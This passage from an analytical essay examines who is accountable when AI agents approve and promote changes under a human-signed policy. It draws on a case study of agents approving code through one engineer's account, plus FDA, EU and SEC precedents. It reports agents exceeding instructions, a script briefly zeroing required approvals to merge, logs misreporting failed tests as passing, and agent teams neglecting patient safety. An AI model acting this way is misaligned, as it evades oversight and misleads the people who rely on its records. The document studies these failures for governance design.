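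Manji searched about 2,240 saved transcripts of agent sessions for commands that approve or merge a change, and matched each command to the event that GitHub recorded afterwards. The event had to follow within ten minutes for a direct command, or within four hours for a script that waits for tests. Between 28 September and 16 October, which Manji calls the gated phase, the lead's account approved 86 changes by colleagues, and all 86 approvals matched commands from agent sessions.

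Manji checked 15 of the approval matches and 15 of the merge matches by hand. All 15 approval matches and 14 of the merge matches were correct. A different agent command had performed the other merge. Fifteen correct approval matches are compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%, so the check is fairly weak, but the records contain no sign that Manji submitted any of the 86 approvals personally.

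The transcripts show which session issued a command, but not who made the decision behind it. Sometimes Manji had decided and a session passed the decision on. At other times Manji told a session to review the change critically and make the decision itself. Manji kept no record of which was which, so a person may have decided on any number of the 71 merges, from none to all. It would be wrong to cite them as 71 merges that no person decided on.

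It is also uncertain who decided on the other 192 merges, which rested on the engineers' accounts. One engineer told Manji that agents read the code and draft the reviews, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines to confirm this.

Many of the approvals from Manji's account came close to delegated promotion. For 57 of the 88 approval commands, the session ran a script that approved a change only if every check on the exact revision had passed. The log showed these approvals as reviews by a senior colleague. If Manji had signed the script's rule as a policy and given the script its own account, the log could have shown who authorised the changes and what carried out the approvals.

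An accurate log would have looked weaker to an auditor, because it would have shown that some changes had no confirmed second reader. SOC 2 expects a company to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but it does not require a second reader. Bashi AI chose review by a second person as its evidence. A signed policy might serve instead, but no auditor has assessed the company's evidence yet.

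Other findings show why clear instructions to the agents were not enough. Of 45 standing corrections that sessions were supposed to follow, 35 existed only as text that no software enforced. An agent told to research a question and take no action merged two changes. The shared account could also alter the settings that protected the main version. On 29 September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

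An engineer approved two changes on condition that the team made a particular fix first, but GitHub counted these as full approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. Manji concludes that reviewers should put conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge, and not in the text of an approval.

The paper covers one small company, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with AI assistance. But the main finding is unflattering to Manji, so deliberate exaggeration is unlikely.

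The problem is probably common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for actions that carry a valid identity but cannot be traced to a task a person authorised. It cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, a vendor, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper's inference that accountability may be absent from about three quarters of deployments goes too far, because an organisation that cannot trace actions in every environment may still be able to trace them in most.

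### Separate identities

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes acting for someone, which it calls "delegation", from acting as someone, which it calls "impersonation". Under delegation, a program keeps its own identity, and the record can show both the program and the person it represents. Under impersonation, other systems cannot tell the program from the person. By this definition, Bashi AI's agents impersonated Manji, although Manji had set up the arrangement and nobody intended to deceive. Maya's executor is a delegate because it publishes edits from its own account and cites her policy.

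Manji recommends giving each kind of agent its own identity and letting only people hold approval credentials. On GitHub, a separate account is not enough, because the permission that lets an agent propose changes also lets it submit reviews. The company therefore also needs to restrict whose approvals count, which it can do by listing certain people as code owners and requiring approval from one of them. Agents can then still comment but cannot satisfy the requirement. Such a list matters more now that Copilot's approvals can count towards GitHub's usual requirement. Manji would also let only people change the protection settings.

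Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, similarly advise organisations not to run agents under shared credentials or those of the person they act for. Each agent's identity should instead be traceable to a named owner. They distinguish between which agent caused an outcome and who authorised it. Bashi AI's transcripts could usually show the first but not the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's credentials should expire and that the agent should not be able to transfer them.

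Even perfect identities would not show whether a person had made a decision. Manji argues that a decision record carries weight only if it comes through a channel that the agent cannot use. If an agent could add the note "Manji agreed to this", the note would show only that the agent said so.

Maya's signature on the policy can be that record, because it captures her decision before any edit exists. This works only if no agent, including any assistant on her laptop, can use her key. A hardware key that needs a physical touch for each signature would help, and she would have to touch it only once every 28 days.

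Most of Manji's remedies are untested. Three days after the study period ended, Bashi AI's agents were still acting through Manji's account, though the company planned to give them their own identity before the audit.

### The operator-of-record draft

*Operator-of-Record* (Aravind, 2026) proposes a standard way to mark whether a person or an agent performed an action. It is an individual Internet-Draft from July 2026 that expires on 20 January 2027. Like the drafts by Nelson, Hassan and Schrock, it has no formal standing.

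Aravind's main example is a digital wallet, an app that holds credentials such as a driving licence. When someone shares a credential, they typically unlock the wallet with a PIN or a fingerprint, and the app produces a cryptographic proof that it controls the right key. The recipient tends to treat this proof as evidence that a person saw and approved the request. But an agent operating the wallet produces an identical proof. The draft therefore adds a field called "opr", for operator of record, which is set to either "human" or "agent" and can also identify the operator.

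The marker must be part of the signed record it describes, so that nobody can change it unnoticed. If the marker is missing, anyone reading the record must not assume that a person acted. Software that decides whether to allow an action must ignore the marker, so an agent gains no permission by posing as a person. Aravind intends the marker mainly for audit records, such as those proposed in another draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026).

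The marker covers only the actor. Correct markers on the 71 approvals at Bashi AI would have read "agent", which would have shown that Manji had not submitted them, but not whether Manji had made the decisions. A signature does not guarantee that the marker is true, since an agent that controls the signing key could write "human". The draft deliberately leaves out remedies and obligations, so it does not address what should follow from a false marker.

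A log needs to include both the operator of record and the promoter of record, two roles with easily confused names. For the late-delivery edit, the operator of record is the executor and the promoter of record is Maya.

### The record for one promotion

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires each log entry to identify the chain of people and agents behind an action, the agent that chose it, the agent that carried it out and the tool that agent used. The entry must also give the authority in force at that moment and the result of every check. Adapted to Maya's system, the entry for the late-delivery edit could look like this:

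| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Removes the second request for the order number from the late-delivery file, with fingerprints of the old and new versions |
| Proposed by | The agent that checks finished conversations, with its identifier and model version |
| Evidence | The test runner's signed report on 400 cases, with 14 newly solved, 2 broken and a p of 0.004 (two-sided) |
| Judged by | The executor, against the policy's fitness floor |
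| Authorised by | Maya, by signing version 1 of the policy |
| Authority at the time | Maya in charge of the support agent, policy in force on day 9 of 28 |
| Checks | Signature, scope, exclusions, caps and evidence all passed |
| Promoted by | The executor, with its software version |
| Account used | The executor's own |
| Reach | 2% of conversations, fourth promotion of the week |
| Human review before promotion | None |

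The executor promoted this edit under a policy that Maya signed, and no person reviewed the edit first. The last row matters most because people tend to assume a review took place unless the record rules it out.

A yes-or-no "reviewed" field would still be too crude for some systems. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) replaces it with classes that show whether an approval could have stopped the action. One class covers approvals that block an action until somebody decides, and another covers evidence that arrives only after the action. Maya's log also has to record whether a person approved the particular edit or only a policy that covers it.

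Suppose the log instead read "Maya reviewed and approved this change". If the edit later caused harm, an investigator would ask why Maya had missed the fault and might advise her to read more carefully, which would not help because she had never seen the edit. With the accurate record, the investigator would examine the test cases, the fitness floor and the scope, where the team can correct the cause. Over a whole term, the false log would also list up to 40 reviews by Maya that never took place.

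The false entry would remain false even if Maya read the edit a week later and agreed with it. Her later reading should have its own dated entry. An entry that read "the system approved this change" would also mislead, because it would omit the person who gave the system its authority. *SARC* warns that a summary such as "the agent decided" loses the difference between a decision somebody delegated and one an agent made on its own. The record therefore has to name both Maya and the executor, although this does not determine who is to blame for any harm.

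### When the executor misreads the policy

Suppose a faulty software update makes the executor skip the list of exclusions and promote an edit that offers refunds. The policy sends such edits to a person, so Maya did not authorise this one. The executor is still the actor, but the promotion has no authoriser, and the log wrongly names Maya even though her signature is valid. The team should keep the original entry and add a correction, so later readers can see both what the executor logged and what was true.

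When the executor correctly applies a bad rule, however, the signer has authorised the change. If Maya's original word list had failed to catch the "money back" edit, she would have authorised it, even if she regretted it, because the policy she signed allowed it.

Some cases fall between the two. If an edit contains "Refund" with a capital letter and the policy lists only "refund", people could disagree about whether the executor misread the rule. Maya can settle many such cases by attaching examples to the policy before she signs it. She could use the 200 old edits she tested the policy on, each marked with the result she expects. An executor that gives a different result on any of them is misreading the policy, and the team can find this out before the executor changes a live file.

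On 1 October, a script at Bashi AI merged four changes and recorded their tests as passing, although three had failed and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The script had checked a combined status instead of the result of the required test. The company had temporarily switched off GitHub's enforcement, so nothing else stopped the merges, and the company's change log repeated the script's error.

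A log written by the executor is therefore poor evidence that the executor worked properly. Manji instead used GitHub's records to recompute whether each merge had a valid approval and a passing test. Checking all 786 changes took roughly a thousand automated queries, few enough to repeat regularly. Maya could have a second program recheck her ten weekly promotions in the same way. That program would need the signed policy, the files and the original test reports, so the log has to keep or link to them and not just record "passed".

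### When a committee signs

Maya's company might give ownership of the policy to a committee of three. The committee would then be the principal, but "the committee" is a poor entry for promoter of record because readers wouldn't know whom to ask. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to particular roles, such as the system's owner or an approval authority. The committee can name its chair as promoter of record, and the log can record that the chair signed on the committee's behalf and link to the vote.

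If the policy takes effect only when two members sign it, both authorised it and the log should name both. It should not name a member who voted against the policy or missed the meeting, since that would be as false as saying Maya had reviewed an edit. Each signer also needs a separate key. If the whole committee shared one key, a valid signature would show only that somebody with access had used it, which is the problem Bashi AI had with Manji's account.

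### When the signer has left

Suppose Maya leaves the company on day 10, the day after the late-delivery edit began its trial. She remains the promoter of record for that trial because she had the authority when the executor started it. Her successor's name should not replace hers, even if the successor now runs the support agent. Full release has to wait for the successor's decision, as it would for a person's decision if the policy had expired.

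The executor's check of the staff directory keeps Maya's policy from running on without her. Reid and colleagues describe a similar danger with agents that start other agents. If the first agent shuts down, the others may carry on with nobody in charge. The researchers propose passing the shutdown on to every agent further down and giving each one a time limit. In Maya's policy, the directory check does the job of the first remedy and the 28-day term does the job of the second.

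The difficult case is an out-of-date directory. If the company takes three days to remove Maya from it and the executor promotes an edit on day 12, every check will pass even though she no longer has authority to delegate. The log should not name her as authoriser, and it cannot name her successor, who knew nothing about the edit. It should record that nobody with current authority approved the promotion. The successor can then decide to keep the edit, and the log should give the date of that decision.

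Bashi AI's records show that 17 changes went into protected parts of the code without meeting the rule in the week before consistent enforcement began. Colleagues later approved 13 of them but never the other four. Manji expects an auditor to treat a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval, but the auditor can do so only if the dates in the record show that the approval came late.

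## Does the signer stay accountable for changes they never saw?

Suppose the executor accepts an edit that deletes the sentence in the late-delivery file telling customers they have 14 days to report a missing parcel. Every check passes, because the test cases measure only whether the support agent answers the customer's question. Three weeks later, the team learns that some customers missed the deadline and lost their claims. Maya never saw the edit, but she authorised it by signing the policy.

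Someone who asks whether Maya is "responsible" for the lost claims could mean any of five things:

| Relation | Question | The missing deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Who or what put the change into effect? | The executor |
| Causing the outcome | Whose actions made a difference to it? | The agent that wrote the edit, the people who wrote the test cases, the executor and Maya |
| Being to blame | Who took less care than they should have? | Perhaps Maya, perhaps the people who wrote the test cases, perhaps nobody |
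| Being legally liable | Whom can a court order to pay? | Most likely the company |
| Being accountable | Who has to explain, and may face consequences? | Maya to her company, and the company to its customers |

A customer can win compensation without finding out who was careless. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

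In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and they only need to be possible. Maya could therefore be fully accountable for the edit and still leave the meeting without blame, because her explanation was good.

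On this definition, an accurate log gives a forum the facts, but Maya is accountable only if somebody is also entitled to question her about them. The executor cannot be accountable, since it can produce a record but has nothing to lose. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people mean when they praise an official for acting responsibly. Maya may be very conscientious and so have the virtue, but the mechanism is absent if nobody can question her.

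### The argument for holding the signer accountable

The argument has four premises:

1. Maya chose the limits.
2. She could foresee the kinds of harm that those limits allow.
3. She could watch the results and stop the process.
4. She has to answer to somebody who can question her and impose consequences.

If all four premises are true, Maya is accountable for every change within the limits, whether or not she saw it. The fourth alone would make her accountable in Bovens's sense, and the other three make it fair to hold her accountable. A company could satisfy the fourth just by announcing that Maya will take the blame for whatever the agents do, so most of the dispute is about the first three.

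### Choice and pressure to sign

Maya decided which files the agents could change, how many customers an edit could reach and how good the evidence had to be. But she may have had little choice about signing. Her manager may have told her to clear the review queue by the end of the month and hinted that somebody else would sign if she refused. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives.

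Ordinary pressure does not remove Maya's choice, since most managers make decisions under deadlines. Serious pressure shifts part of the accountability to the person who applies it. If Maya asked for a cap of 1% and her manager insisted on 2%, the manager should sign for that number and explain it if something goes wrong. The company can also protect her choice by letting signers refuse or set tighter limits without penalty. If Maya knows the limits are dangerous and signs without objecting, she still deserves some of the blame.

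### Foresight and opaque changes

Maya could not have predicted that an agent would delete the sentence about the deadline. In 2004, Matthias made a general argument about cases like this. We usually hold a machine's operator responsible because the manual explains what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways neither its maker nor its operator could predict.

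One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this particular failure, so Matthias considers it unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He calls such cases a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it.

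Matthias adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but it is the main one in Maya's case. Her company will ask why her policy let agents delete that kind of sentence when no test would detect the loss, not why the agent deleted this one, and she can answer without having seen the edit.

Matthias also argues that errors are unavoidable in systems that learn by trial and error. This strengthens the case for holding Maya accountable, because she could expect some bad edits even if she could not predict any particular one. Her fitness floor reflects this, since it tolerates a few broken cases.

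If no careful person would have thought of deadlines, the company should not blame Maya. Dykstra recommends keeping a register of what remains untested or unexplained, with an owner and a response for each entry. Maya could attach such a register to her policy and note in it that the tests do not check whether replies keep important deadlines. She could not then claim that the risk was unforeseeable, but her company would have had the chance to object before she signed.

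Some harm will still be nobody's fault. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. Maya's company can likewise pay the customers who lost their claims without first finding someone to blame.

### Volume, time and power

A signer can lose track of what a policy is doing if the policy accepts too many changes. Meta's RADAR reviews more than 25,000 changes on a busy day, so a person checking them all in eight hours would have just over one second for each. No signer could answer for the details of those changes, but a signer could answer for the risk threshold, the daily limits and the rate of incidents. The signer can also limit the volume, so a signer who allows more changes than anyone can monitor has to explain that decision too.

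Maya cannot use this excuse. Reading ten edits a week would take her about two hours, so she leaves them unread by choice.

A stronger objection is that the signer may lack the time or power to intervene. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person can be blamed for a failure even though they had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

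In 1979, a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and managers had known for weeks about problems in the part of the plant where the accident began. Even so, news reports mainly blamed human error.

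Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had only minutes to work out what was happening. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

Maya is in a better position than these operators, who had to act within minutes in systems that other people had designed. She wrote the limits herself, without time pressure, and can suspend the policy whenever she likes. She would be in a moral crumple zone if her company set the limits for her, or if she needed permission to suspend the policy from somebody who was never available. The teammate on duty when complaints arrive is probably more likely to be blamed unfairly, because the log will show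 that they failed to roll the edit back in time, even though they did not choose the limits.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. In six known accidents, it gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The lawsuits and the press blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Maya's company could likewise examine the records before it names anyone responsible.

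The operator is sometimes partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to identify the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but investigators also found that the safety driver was streaming a television show shortly before the crash. Elish's account ends before the legal outcome. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. A fair inquiry has to examine both the system's design and the operator's conduct.

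### When a signature only reassures people

Having to answer to someone does little for accountability if the questions are a formality. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in recent American policy on government AI, and doubts that it is enough to preserve accountability. A rule that requires oversight people cannot carry out can make matters worse, because it lets an organisation defend a flawed system by pointing to the person in charge of it, without anyone having to fix the flaws.

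Maya's signature could have the same effect. If anyone asked whether agents should be rewriting customer support instructions at all, the company could point to her name and the expiry date. Dykstra uses the term "liability sink" for a person who absorbs an organisation's responsibility without being able to understand or challenge what the system does.

Delegated promotion doesn't misrepresent what the person did, because nobody claims that Maya checked each edit, but it can still give people false confidence that somebody chose the limits well. One way to test that confidence is to ask the company what evidence would make it refuse to renew the policy. If no number of rollbacks or bad audit results would, the signature is a formality. Whoever questions Maya should also have no stake in keeping the queue short, which probably rules out the manager who wanted it cleared.

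### How other institutions handle advance approval

Regulators and courts have dealt with similar questions for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, regulates medical software that changes after it goes on sale. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) describes the changes in such a plan as pre-authorised by the FDA. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again each time.

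The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. These parts correspond closely to Maya's scope, her fitness floor and her limits on blast radius. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties, although the plans have a basis in a 2022 statute.

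The main difference from Maya's policy is that an outside body examines the manufacturer's plan before it takes effect. Maya's company could copy this by having somebody outside her team read the policy before she signs it.

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A provider, usually the company that develops the system, must have it assessed before selling it and again after any "substantial modification". Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

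The Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses Elish's worry directly, because the organisation must give overseers actual power over the system.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Maya's support agent would probably not count as high-risk, so for her the Act is only an example to follow.

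A US rule for stockbrokers resembles delegated promotion more closely. Many brokers let customers' computers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name, too quickly for a person to check. The market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires the broker to have automated limits that block orders if they exceed a preset credit or capital threshold or look like mistakes. The broker must review the limits regularly, and its chief executive, who does not see the orders, must certify every year that the limits comply with the rule.

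The first enforcement case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a trading firm, over a faulty software update. On 1 August 2012, the firm's system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. Before trading began, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million and did not charge the chief executive, which shows that the organisation may be the one that pays even where the law requires a personal certification.

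Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. Here the "agent" is a person or an organisation, and the "principal" is whoever they act for. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it, not as an agent. On that view, Maya is her company's agent and the executor is the company's tool.

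An agent's acts within their authority bind the principal, even if the principal doesn't know about each one. An unauthorised act can also bind the principal if the principal's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A principal can adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but the principal must generally know the important facts.

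Contract law has a related rule. As Ibrahim and Li explain, a delegator who hands work to a delegate normally keeps the duty unless the "obligee", who is entitled to have the work done, agrees to release them. Maya likewise still owes her company proper care of the support agent's files after software takes over the routine decisions.

| | Who answers for a change or act within the limits | Who answers for one outside them |
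|---|---|---|
| FDA plans | The manufacturer, which must follow its own plan | The manufacturer, which may need a new authorisation first |
| EU AI Act | The provider, without a new assessment | Whoever makes a substantial modification, who takes on the provider's duties |
| Market access rule | The broker, for whether the limits were reasonable | The broker, for letting the order through |
| Agency law | The principal | Usually the agent, unless the principal appeared to give authority or later adopts the act |

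None of these systems excuses an organisation merely because nobody looked at the particular change. They are good precedents for holding Maya's company accountable for edits that nobody read, but weaker ones for holding Maya personally accountable, since most of these duties fall on organisations.

Delegating to software also differs from delegating to a person. Dykstra points out that an organisation can question and discipline a colleague who approves a change, and that a colleague will often admit to being unsure. If Maya had handed the decisions to a deputy, the deputy would share the accountability. Because the executor cannot share it, more stays with Maya and the people who maintain the software.

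### Does naming one person help?

In large organisations, it can be hard to find anybody who should answer for a decision. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands" and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for everything, or judge individuals by what they contributed. He considers the last the fairest, though it takes the most work. Maya's customers can turn to the company. Inside the company, an inquiry can start with the named signer, but Maya should not have to answer for everyone else's part.

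Naming somebody may also prevent harm, because people in a group often leave a problem to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents do the same. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

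In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 with the other two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task are therefore weak evidence of how a team of its agents will behave on another.

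In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. Across the models, the single agent's estimated advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. One weakness of this evidence is that the language model used to identify the behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's result. The behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

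Srinivasan and colleagues then made one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across models. Neither telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap.

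These results come only from agents, all of them Claude models, so they do not show that a person who signs a policy becomes more careful. Maya can apply them directly to her proposing agents by making one of them responsible for the safety of the files as a whole. The safety lead had both the responsibility for problems and the power to fix them. A human signer may need both too, but the results only suggest this as an idea worth testing.

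### Who answers when Maya's policy fails

Customers can hold the company to account in each of the following four failures, because they dealt with the company and knew nothing about its policy. Who has to answer inside the company depends on the failure.

The edit that removed the deadline was within the limits, but it caused harm. Maya authorised it, so she has to explain why agents could delete such sentences and why no test covered deadlines. Whether she is to blame depends on what she could have known. If a teammate had rejected a similar deletion among the 200 old edits she used to try out the policy, she had a warning. If she had no warning, and an independent reader of the policy also missed the problem, she probably deserves little blame. Either way, she has to correct the policy before it accepts more edits. The company can use the log to find the affected customers and waive the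 deadline for them.

In the second failure, the faulty update makes the executor skip the exclusions and accept a refund edit that Maya did not authorise. The people who maintain the executor have to explain why they released the update and why their tests missed the fault. Maya answers only for how she responded to any warnings. If she had seen two refund edits go live and done nothing, she would be in much the same position as the Knight Capital staff who ignored the emails.

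Falsified evidence is harder to judge, because every part of the system can appear to work. Suppose an engineer uses the test runner's key to sign a report for a test that never ran. The executor finds a valid signature and good results, and accepts the edit. Maya's policy requires a real test, so she did not authorise this edit either, though nobody could have known that from the log. The engineer is to blame. If an agent forged the report, the company has to ask who let it access the key, and whether an outsider planted instructions in something the agent read.

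Maya still has to explain why she trusted the reports. She would have a good answer if the key was well protected and somebody reran a few tests each term to check the results. If she had also looked at the edit after its promotion and endorsed it because of the forged report, her endorsement should count for little, for the same reason that ratification requires knowledge of the important facts.

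In the last failure, the policy lapses on day 28, but the executor keeps using a stored copy and accepts three more edits on day 30. Maya's signature covered only 28 days, so nobody authorised these edits. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) proposes that whoever holds a mandate over an AI agent answers for what it does while the mandate is in force. When there is no mandate, responsibility rests with the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Under this rule, the company answers for the day 30 edits, and in practice that means the team that runs the software. Maya shares the blame only if she noticed the new promotions and let them continue.

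The three edits may be good, and someone with current authority can decide to keep them, but they must read them first. Signing a new policy on day 31 would not be enough, because it would authorise future edits without showing that anyone had read the three already in use.
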